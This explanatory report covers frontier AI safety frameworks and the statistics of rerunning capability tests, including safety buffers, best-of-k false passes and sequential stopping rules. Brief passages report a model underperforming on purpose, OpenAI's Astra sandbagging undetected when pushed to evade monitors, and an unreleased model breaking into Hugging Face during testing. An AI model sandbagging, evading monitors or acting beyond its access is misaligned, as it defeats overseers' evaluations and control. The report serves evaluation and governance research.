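# Safety margins, run counts and disclosure of failed tests in frontier AI safety frameworks

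## What safety frameworks promise and what counts as rerunning a test

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for managing severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the abilities that would be dangerous, tests new models for them, and commits to strengthening safeguards or holding a model back if it finds them. Most frameworks cover help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research. Some also cover models that deceive or work against the people operating them.

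METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, put the idea forward in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2025) listed among its work on the commitments companies made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul. The UK government backed the same approach in 2023 in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to particular safeguards at each one, and being ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Legislators in California,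 New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

### From threat to safeguard

A framework centers on if-then commitments. The developer starts from a threat, meaning a plausible path to severe harm. One example is a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the expertise. The developer then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that path possible. OpenAI's framework, as excerpted by METR, sets one such threshold at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats.

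Developers then test the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices and measured how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. The company must then decide whether the results put the model over the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level, and during development as well for models at "Critical".

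Crossing a threshold does not by itself forbid release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document published with the model to describe its tests and their results, reports that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and build attacks that use them, and it does not need step-by-step human direction. OpenAI still released it in September 2026, after adding stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full activity, and encryption of its checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training).

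A capability threshold describes a real-world outcome, such as a novice succeeding with a weapon, which no developer can test directly. A score on a set of tasks is evidence about whether a model has reached that threshold. Developers therefore often set an alert threshold, a test score below the capability threshold that signals the capability threshold may be near. Google DeepMind's early-warning evaluations serve this purpose. Companies mostly leave their own staff to judge what a score implies about the capability threshold, and repeated testing could do the most damage at this step.

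The if-then structure has also loosened since 2023. Under its first policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version, rewritten in February 2026 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), separates Anthropic's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its test results and its reasons for thinking the risks justified. It still commits to delay, but only in certain scenarios, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements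 if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4. Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025 and introduced it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). In April 2026, the company added a lower tier of "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner.

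OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). It had concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber level, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The rewrite does not seem to have appeared. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify safety documentation for training. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on its *Safety* news page include no new version, so Version 2, from April 2025, is the latest known text. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a companion document for Californian and European law, and OpenAI describes the Preparedness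 Framework as its foundation.

| Developer | Framework | Latest known version | Levels that trigger action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 (rewrite announced August 2026) | High, Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels |
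| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | Moderate, high and critical risk |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | Low to critical risk |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | Critical Capability Thresholds |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 | Quantitative thresholds |

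The remaining companies on METR's list are Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. More changes are likely. Anthropic plans a further framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

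### Tests of ability and tests of behaviour

Developers run two kinds of test before releasing a model. Ability tests measure what the model can do when it tries, such as breaking into a protected network. Behaviour tests measure what it tends to do, such as exceeding its authorisation or helping with a harmful request. Either kind can have a release threshold, meaning that the model must score low enough on the ability test, or misbehave rarely enough on the behaviour test, before deployment. OpenAI now requires Astra models to pass a behaviour test with such a threshold before its staff can use them widely.

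Prompting a model badly lowers its score. This hurts the developer on an ordinary benchmark, where a high score helps to sell the product, but on a test of dangerous ability a low score permits release. The number of attempts also affects the score. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving each hacking task in a test. If testers allow one attempt per task, it will score about 10 percent. If they allow ten attempts and count the best, the same model will score about 65 percent.

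Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, further training and repeated attempts. METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve frameworks. In an October 2024 entry in its policy change log, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several answers, and letting the model reason step by step. The company judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. A model might also underperform on purpose, and Astra could do so without detection when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade its monitors.

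Weak effort can also make behaviour tests less informative, since testers who don't push the model hard will find few failures. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to manipulation, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attack in a series, so a longer series makes the test harder. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, cautioning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

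### The forms a rerun can take

A run is one complete execution of a test suite on one version of a model. A rerun is any further run after a result is known, and reruns differ in what the developer changes. They are a concern after a failed run, which is a valid run whose result would have blocked release or required stronger safeguards. A developer that keeps testing after a failed run may get a false pass, meaning a favourable result for a model that is over the threshold, and each extra try raises the chance of one.

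| What changes | A good reason | How it can produce a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | To see how much scores vary by chance | The developer keeps the most favourable result |
| Prompts or tools | The first set-up held the model back | A set-up that suits the model less replaces a better one |
| Scoring | The grader made mistakes | The developer redefines success after seeing the answers |
| Tasks | The old tasks were flawed or too easy | Harder tasks replace those the model solved |
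| Checkpoint | The developer will release a later version | The developer tries several and picks the luckiest |
| The model, through retraining | Training removed the fault | Training covered only the cases in the test |

Most of these changes are routine. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones. On 22 September 2026 it revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. On the same day it reported that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix and left the old results in the main text, so readers can compare the two sets.

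A developer can legitimately test again if a technical fault, such as a broken tool or a scoring error, invalidated the run. It can also test again after a real fix to the model, because it is then testing something new. Changing the prompts after a failed ability test is much harder to defend. If a model has shown a dangerous ability under fair conditions, a later low score with different prompts is evidence about the prompts, because the model still has the ability. This is slightly less clear for multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess its way to a high score, but the remedy then is to count all the runs together.

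Even legitimate reasons for rerunning a test are hard for outsiders to judge. Suppose a model fails a test of dangerous abilities by scoring too high, and an engineer then discovers that the grader gave credit for wrong answers. The team is right to run the test again. But if the model had passed, probably nobody would have looked for faults, and a broken tool that lowered the score would have stayed broken. A team that looks for faults only after a failed test will bias its results towards passing, even if everyone acts in good faith.

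Retraining raises a similar problem. It can correct the general tendency behind a failure or only the model's responses to the particular examples in the test, and the new score may look the same either way. In its tests against known attacks, OpenAI drew half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training. This is a useful check, though it depends on the company keeping that attacker model separate from training.

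In one case in Anthropic's log, the public record does not show whether the company replaced a test because a model had failed it. Anthropic's first policy specified placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. By October 2024 the company had replaced them, although on one reading the policy required it to amend the text first. Anthropic said the new tasks made the assessment stronger. Nothing in its account suggests that a model had failed the old tasks, but a developer whose model had failed could have given the same explanation.

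### Four provisions and how to judge them

Four kinds of provision could limit developers' freedom in how they run and report safety tests. The first is a safety buffer, a gap between the level that triggers action and the level thought dangerous, so that a score that is slightly too low by chance does less harm. The second fixes the number of runs and how their results are combined. The third sets a minimum of elicitation effort and a rule for when it may stop. The fourth requires disclosure of unfavourable results, including those that a later run replaced.

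For any rule on safety margins, run counts or disclosure of failed tests, it matters whether the developer fixed the rule before knowing the result, whether the rule is public, and whether an outsider can check that the developer kept to it. A developer that chooses its safety margin after seeing the scores can set the margin to fit them. Outsiders can't hold a developer to a rule they haven't seen. Even with a public rule of one run per model, a developer could carry out five runs and report the best, and only someone with access to its records would notice.

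Anthropic commits to commissioning a third-party review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures about once a year. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors would have a secure environment on site and discussions with employees. Under arrangements like these, assessors could see records of abandoned runs if they ask for them and the company agrees.

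Fixing rules in advance is the hardest of the three to get. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its prespecified evaluations, along with the sixfold buffer of its first policy. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. In its current policy, Anthropic still says it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a good argument for leaving the choice of tasks open, because a developer stuck with a two-year-old test would learn little about a new model. But a company that expects to replace its tests can still decide beforehand how many runs will count, what makes a run invalid, and whether it will publish the old test's results next to the new one's.

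## How repeated testing changes the chance of a favourable result

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Rerunning an unchanged test can therefore produce a false pass by chance. The probability depends mainly on the number of runs and on which results count.

### The chance of at least one false pass

Let p be the chance of a false pass in a single run. A run then catches the model with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that luck in one has no bearing on luck in the others, the chance that all k runs catch the model is (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one run is a false pass, and the chance of that is:

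1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5 percent, the chance of at least one false pass is 23 percent for 5 runs, 40 percent for 10 and 64 percent for 20. If a developer was willing to carry out ten runs and stop at the first favourable one, its procedure had a 40 percent chance of a false pass, even if it stopped after two. The formula also covers behaviour tests, where p is the chance that a model that behaves badly too often does well in one run by luck.

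### How much margin repeated runs require

A safety buffer makes p smaller. How large the buffer must be depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a score and the model's true success rate. For a test with n tasks and a true success rate of r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). With 100 tasks and a true rate of 50 percent, it is 5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the same case to show that a model with 52 right answers out of 100 is not reliably better than one with 50.

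Suppose a score of 50 percent is thought dangerous, and a model's true score is exactly 50 percent. Without a buffer, the model would pass about half the time. Scores roughly follow a bell curve, in which 5 percent of results fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the average. With a standard error of 5 points, the developer must set its alert threshold 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 points lower, at about 41.8 percent, to limit false passes to 5 percent.

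This margin is enough for one run. If the developer may report the best of ten runs, each run needs a much smaller chance of a false pass, q, to keep the overall chance at 5 percent. Solving 1 − (1 − q)^10 = 0.05 gives a q of about 0.5 percent, which lies 2.57 standard errors below the middle of the curve, so the margin has to be 12.8 points. In general, the margin is z × √(r(1 − r)/n), where z is the number of standard errors below the middle that cuts off the lowest 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k) of the curve, k is the number of runs, and α is the overall rate of false passes the developer will accept.

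| Runs, with the best one reported | Chance of a false pass if the margin stays at 8.2 points | Margin that holds it to 5%, 100 tasks | Margin that holds it to 5%, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8.2 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 23% | 11.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 40% | 12.8 points | 6.4 points |
| 20 | 64% | 14.0 points | 7.0 points |

The required margin grows slowly with the number of runs, so a generous buffer can make up for a moderate number of reruns. But the developer has to know the number of runs when it sets the buffer. In this example, the lowest of ten scores is on average 7.7 points below the true rate, which would use up nearly all of a buffer meant for one run.

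### Which result counts

A developer that runs a test several times can report the most favourable, the average or the most adverse result. With ten independent runs of the 100-task test, these options require very different margins.

| Result that counts | Margin that holds false passes to 5% | What happens as the developer adds runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable run | 12.8 points | False passes become more likely |
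| Average of all runs | 2.6 points | The estimate becomes more accurate |
| Most adverse run | None | Any model finds it harder to pass |

Averaging several runs reduces the error because good and bad luck partly cancel. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, from 5 points for one run to 1.6 for ten. If the most adverse run decides the result, a model gets a false pass only when every run is favourable. The probability of this is p^k for k independent runs, where p is the chance that any one run is favourable. Even without a safety margin, a model exactly at the dangerous level has an even chance of passing each run, so it would pass all ten only about once in a thousand times.

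Judging a model by its most adverse run can often fail models that are safe. With the alert threshold at 41.8 percent, a model with a true rate of 35 percent passes a single run about nine times in ten, but it passes ten in a row less than half the time. This gives the developer a reason to run the test as few times as possible, so the rule only works with a minimum number of runs, while a rule that lets the developer report its best run needs a maximum.

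A developer can also combine runs task by task, counting a task as solved if the model succeeds in any run, or only if it succeeds in every run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, ten times on 500 software tasks. The model solved 34.4 percent of the tasks in an average run. From the ten runs, they estimated that it would solve 52.9 percent at least once in five tries and 15.5 percent in all five. For a test of dangerous ability, the at-least-once rate is the relevant figure if an attacker could try repeatedly in the real world. Anthropic's one-in-ten scoring rule follows similar reasoning.

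Another drawback of picking the most extreme run is that faulty runs often have extreme scores. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, including the seven with the highest scores. Excluding these ten lowered the top score considerably but barely changed the spread between the six averages. On a test of dangerous ability, the lowest score may well come from a run with a broken tool.

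### Reruns on the same tasks

The figures so far assume that the runs are independent, but reruns usually use the same tasks. If the test happens to contain tasks that a model is unusually bad at, the model will score too low in every run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate this kind of error from ordinary luck. They write the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, as:

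(σ² + μ/R) / N

N is the number of tasks and R is the number of runs. The term σ² measures how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, and μ measures how much its results vary when it repeats a task. More runs shrink only the part that contains μ, while more tasks shrink both parts.

The correlation between two runs on the same tasks is σ²/(σ² + μ). A correlation of zero means the runs are independent, and a correlation of one means they always give the same score. Zhou and colleagues gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, five times with each of two prompts, and found a median correlation of 0.744. The average model got the same result on all five tries, either solving the problem every time or failing every time, for about 80 percent of the problems.

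The formula can be applied to correlated runs by splitting each score's error into a part that all the runs share and a part specific to each run. For any given value of the shared part, the runs are independent and 1 − (1 − p)^k applies, with p depending on that value. Averaging the result over all possible values of the shared part gives the overall chance. With a correlation of 0.744 and the 8.2-point margin, the chance of at least one false pass is about 13 percent for 5 runs, 17 percent for 10 and 22 percent for 20. These figures are lower than the 23, 40 and 64 percent for independent runs but higher than the 5 percent for a single run.

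Correlation between runs also makes averaging less useful. In the 100-task example, ten runs would cut the required margin from 8.2 points to 2.6 if they were independent, but only to 7.2 at a correlation of 0.744. Zhou and colleagues calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the uncertainty by 14 percent for the median model and by 23 percent at most. They used settings that make a model's answers less random than usual, so repetition might help more with other settings. Still, a developer that wants a more accurate result should generally add tasks before adding runs.

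Wang found that when two models are compared on the same questions, differences in difficulty largely cancel, and random variation in the answers is typically the larger source of error. Averaging several runs then helps a great deal. With a release threshold set at a fixed score, there is no second model to compare against, so error from the choice of tasks doesn't cancel.

### Reruns on related checkpoints

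A developer can also test several checkpoints or variants of a model and choose among them. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before one release and published the best. In a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a company that tested 20 variants and published the best gained about 50 rating points. The arithmetic is the same for a developer that wants a low score.

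Related variants tend to make the same mistakes, so testing them gives fewer independent chances at a favourable result than testing the same number of unrelated models. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 variants needed the same margin as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar the variants were.

A developer can't assume that two checkpoints are nearly interchangeable in testing because they agree on most questions. In one family of small models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across individual questions but only 0.46 for the overall score. The score gave equal weight to two benchmarks, one with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319. The smaller benchmark contributed about 91 percent of the random variation in the score, and the model variants differed more on it. When the researchers treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark as the random element, the correlation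 rose to 0.92.

Even if the correlation between results is unknown, the chance of at least one false pass in k tries cannot exceed k × p, where p is the chance of a false pass on each try. Ten tries at 0.5 percent each therefore give at most a 5 percent chance. This limit applies to variants that the developer chose before testing. Yang and Chen's calculations do not cover variants that a developer builds in response to earlier scores, such as a model retrained after a failed run. A checkpoint may also score low because it is less capable, in which case the favourable result is correct.

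### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer can raise the chance of a false pass even if it counts every run. Suppose it adds tasks in batches and checks after each batch whether the pooled score from all results so far is low enough to conclude that the model is below the dangerous level. Statisticians call it optional stopping if the developer ends the test as soon as the score meets that condition. The pooled score drifts up and down by chance, and the developer stops when it is low.

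Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the size of this effect in 1969 for medical researchers who check a trial's results while patients are still joining. In their setting, the error is declaring one treatment better when both are equally good. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for a test with a 5 percent chance of error at each look.

| Looks at the pooled data | Chance of at least one false result |
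|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten looks at accumulating data give a 19 percent chance of at least one false positive, compared with 40 percent for ten independent runs, because each look includes all the earlier data. The chance keeps rising with more looks and reaches 100 percent if they are unlimited. A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, gave 37.6 percent for 100 looks. These figures count errors in both directions, but a release test can falsely pass in only one, so the numbers for AI tests would differ a little.

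The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that testing until the result is favourable is hard to detect from the data alone, because one needs to know how the researcher decided when to stop. An outside reviewer of an AI test would need the same information, for example from preregistration, a public record of the plan made before testing.

### How to correct for repeated looks

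Statisticians have developed several ways to check results early without raising the overall chance of error. In the simplest, a group-sequential design, the researcher fixes the number of looks in advance and applies a stricter limit at each one than a single test would need. Pocock calculated that keeping the overall chance of error at 5 percent requires a limit of 1.58 percent at each of five looks, 1.06 percent at each of ten, or 0.75 percent at each of twenty.

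Suppose a developer plans five batches of 100 new tasks and will check the results after each batch. A limit of 1.58 percent at each check corresponds to 2.41 standard errors. If the dangerous level is again 50 percent, the pooled score must be at least 12.1 points below that level to end the test after the first batch, but only 5.4 points below it after all five. Half of the 5 percent covers errors in the other direction, so the chance of a false pass over the whole procedure is 2.5 percent.

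Pocock illustrated the method with a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the last of five looks, the difference between the combinations met the usual 5 percent limit but not the method's limit of 1.58 percent. He called the result interesting but inconclusive.

The limit can differ between looks. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, describe two common alternatives for five looks. The Peto method sets a limit of 0.1 percent for the first four looks and 5 percent for the last. The O'Brien-Fleming method starts with a very strict limit, which rises to about 4 percent by the last look. Both make it hard to stop early, when there is little data and scores vary widely.

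Group-sequential designs assume that the researcher knows the schedule. Error spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. The researcher treats the 5 percent as a budget and decides in advance how much of it may be gone by each stage of the test. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives two standard formulas, where t is the share of the planned data collected so far:

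- Similar to Pocock's limits: α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)
- Similar to O'Brien and Fleming's limits: 2 × (1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here α is the total budget, z is 1.96 if the budget is 5 percent, and Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. By halfway through the test, the first formula lets the researcher use 3.1 of the 5 percentage points, while the second allows only 0.6. At each look, the researcher calculates the limit that uses exactly the amount available at that point. The looks can come earlier or later than planned, but not because of the results. A developer could look after 180 tasks instead of 200 because its servers were busy, but not because the score had just dropped.

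A confidence sequence removes this last restriction. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval has a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate at a sample size the researcher chose beforehand. Someone who recalculates it after every task will eventually get an interval that misses the true rate. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true rate. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that the guarantee therefore holds whenever the researcher stops, even if they stop because of the results.

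A researcher can build a confidence sequence by imagining a series of bets against each possible value of the true rate, starting each series with a stake of 1. If a value is correct, the bets against it are fair or worse for the bettor, so the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher rules out every value for which the stake reaches 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

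*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) notes that the freedom to check results at any time requires a wider interval. For a common version of the method, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors to each side, compared with 2.0 for an ordinary interval. With 500 tasks and a true rate near 50 percent, that is about 6.8 percentage points instead of 4.4. The design with five planned looks needed 5.4 points.

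Medicine has used the older methods for decades. In 1974 Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, urged researchers to state in the trial plan how many times they would look at the data, and when. American and European drug regulators endorsed planned group-sequential designs in 1998, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025).

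In AI testing, all of these corrections work only if the developer counts every valid result. A confidence sequence lets the developer stop at any time, but not leave out a bad batch. Each batch also needs new tasks. A developer that keeps repeating the same 100 tasks will learn the model's success rate on them very precisely, but little about the model's general ability. If the developer changes the prompts or the model between batches, the pooled results no longer describe a single system.

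### How much scores vary in practice

Several studies measured how much scores change when researchers repeat a test with identical settings. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) repeated a test of how well AI agents use software tools. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) did the same with tasks in particle physics software, and *AgentLens* (2026) with coding scenarios. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, covers many benchmarks. The table gives the standard deviation between runs, which is the typical distance of one run's score from the average.

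| Source | Identical runs | Size of test | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 for each of 12 set-ups | 500 tasks | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* | 23 of one set-up | 95 tasks | 5.4 points |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | 5 for each of 10 models | 28 tasks | 1.3 points on average, 2.8 at most |
| *AgentLens* | 5 of one model | 32 scenarios | 0.9 points |
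| *Jais 3* | 3 for each model | 100 questions (the most variable benchmark) | 3.1 points on average, 4.2 at most |

All of these tests measure ordinary abilities, so the figures are only a rough guide to tests of dangerous ones. Most of the variation is modest. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the highest and lowest of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. If every task were an independent coin toss, weighted by the model's average success rate, the standard deviation for 500 tasks would be about 2 points. They measured about half that for two of the set-ups, which had average scores of 31.4 and 63.5 percent. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.75 between runs, close to the median that Zhou and colleagues found.

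The tool-use test was much less stable. Its 23 runs ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, and the standard deviation was slightly larger than coin tosses would produce. Some of the variation came from the grader, a language model that wrote new scoring criteria for each run, so the same work could receive a different mark. Repeating a test with such a grader gives a developer extra chances of a favourable result, because the scoring varies as well as the model's work.

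Small tests can give consistent results. The physics test had only 28 tasks in its main suite, but 82.5 percent of the combinations of model and task had the same outcome in all five runs. Consistency depends largely on how many tasks are at the edge of a model's ability. In *AgentLens*, half of the 32 scenarios switched between pass and fail, yet the overall index hardly changed. Scoring systems can also magnify small changes. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), one model's rating on the same programming contests ranged from 1,483 to 1,832 over three runs.

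A few runs are not enough to detect small differences reliably. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, researchers need about 9 runs of each agent to reliably detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared averages of three runs, the weaker combination came out ahead between 28 and 44 percent of the time.

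These measurements suggest how much a developer could gain from identical reruns. The lowest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. On a test like the one Bjarnason and colleagues used, that is 2 or 3 points, which a moderate safety buffer would cover. On the tool-use test, it is about 8 points. Changing the set-up can matter more. When Bjarnason and colleagues changed only DeepSWE-preview's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, the model's average score fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent.

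## Margins below capability thresholds

A model keeps improving between tests, so its developer needs a warning some time before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both gave this reason for the safety buffers in their first frameworks. Neither mentioned that scores also vary by chance, which the margin formula for repeated runs is meant to cover.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

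Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help.

Anthropic explained that stopping just short of ASL-3 is difficult because developers train models in large steps and serious tests take a long time. It measured progress in effective compute, which is roughly the computation a model would have needed without recent improvements in training methods. The company committed to test for ASL-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to detect gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while a model would still need six times as much effective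 compute to reach ASL-3.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. The alert threshold is then 100 units. If Anthropic tests the model at 99 units and finds nothing, the next test comes at 396 units, when the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This remaining margin was meant to let Anthropic continue training during the tests. The company expected to end up with models slightly below the level of concern, and to pause there unless the ASL-3 safeguards were ready.

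Anthropic had to convert its safety buffer, a sixfold difference in effective compute, into a test score. For autonomous abilities, it listed five placeholder tasks that would each take an expert about two to eight hours. One was to fine-tune an open model so that it insulted anyone who asked for its birthday and otherwise behaved normally. The model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and the alert threshold was passing half of the tasks. Anthropic called this threshold conservative and said it implemented the safety buffer, but gave no calculation connecting it to the sixfold difference.

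If a model reached the alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and analyse the risk. It could resume training once it had defined the next safety level and put the matching security in place, or once it had replaced a test that proved too cautious. If the model had already passed ASL-3, the company would lock down access to its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and consider deleting them.

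### What chance and reruns do to a growth buffer

Anthropic relied on the same factor of six for several purposes. It had to cover growth between tests and training during them, and help compensate for tests in the middle of training, when a model may not yet show its full ability. Anthropic also expected that, with the buffer, it would not have to withdraw a model already in use in most cases where it discovered that it had underestimated the model. All of these could use up the buffer before chance had any effect.

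The five-task test shows how much chance could matter. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task. Anthropic wanted to count such a model as capable, because a developer can probably raise that success rate easily. With ten attempts per task, the model has a 65 percent chance of solving any given task and a 77 percent chance of solving at least three of the five, which would reach the alert threshold. A single run therefore has a 23 percent chance of a false pass, in which a capable model stays below the threshold. If the developer can use the most favourable of several runs, that chance rises to 55 percent with three runs and 73 percent with five.

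Comparing a buffer in effective compute with an error in percentage points requires an assumption about how quickly scores rise. Suppose a model gains 5 points on a 100-task test each time its effective compute doubles, and a score of 50 percent is thought dangerous. A sixfold buffer is about 2.6 doublings, or 12.9 points, which puts the alert threshold at about 37 percent. That buffer is just enough to limit false passes to 5 percent for the best of ten independent runs. But the planned interval between tests, a fourfold increase in effective compute, uses up 10 of the 12.9 points.

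| True success rate at the test | Chance of scoring below 37% in one run | Chance in at least one of ten independent runs | True rate after another fourfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 96% | 50% |
| 43% | 11% | 70% | 53% |
| 47% | 2% | 20% | 57% |

All three models in the table are below the dangerous level when the developer tests them. But after a false pass the developer continues training, and each model reaches or exceeds that level by the next compute-based test. Reruns on the same tasks would raise the chance of a false pass less than the table shows, because their errors are correlated. The three-month test might also come sooner and give the developer another chance to catch the mistake. Still, a buffer large enough to cover growth between tests leaves little margin for the error added when a developer retests until it gets a low score.

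The result depends heavily on how fast scores rise. If the model gained 3 points per doubling, the same factor of six would give a buffer of 7.8 points, which is slightly too small for even one run. At 10 points per doubling, the buffer would be 26 points, but growth between tests would take up 20 of them.

### From a number to a written case

In October 2024, after its first year under the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. The company thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time, but added that it might need quantitative predictions later. It had also completed its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and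 said the delay had given its teams time to improve them.

The second version of the policy, published the same month, replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect the results. Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but extended the three-month deadline to six months, because the shorter deadline had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

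Version 2.2, from May 2025, shows how the new approach worked. Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had tested fully, meaning a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If so, it had to show that the model was sufficiently far below each capability threshold. Anthropic required four things for this:

- an account of the most likely ways in which someone could misuse the model
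- strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that researchers with realistic resources could not get useful results from it
- an informal forecast of how much scores would rise before the next full round of tests

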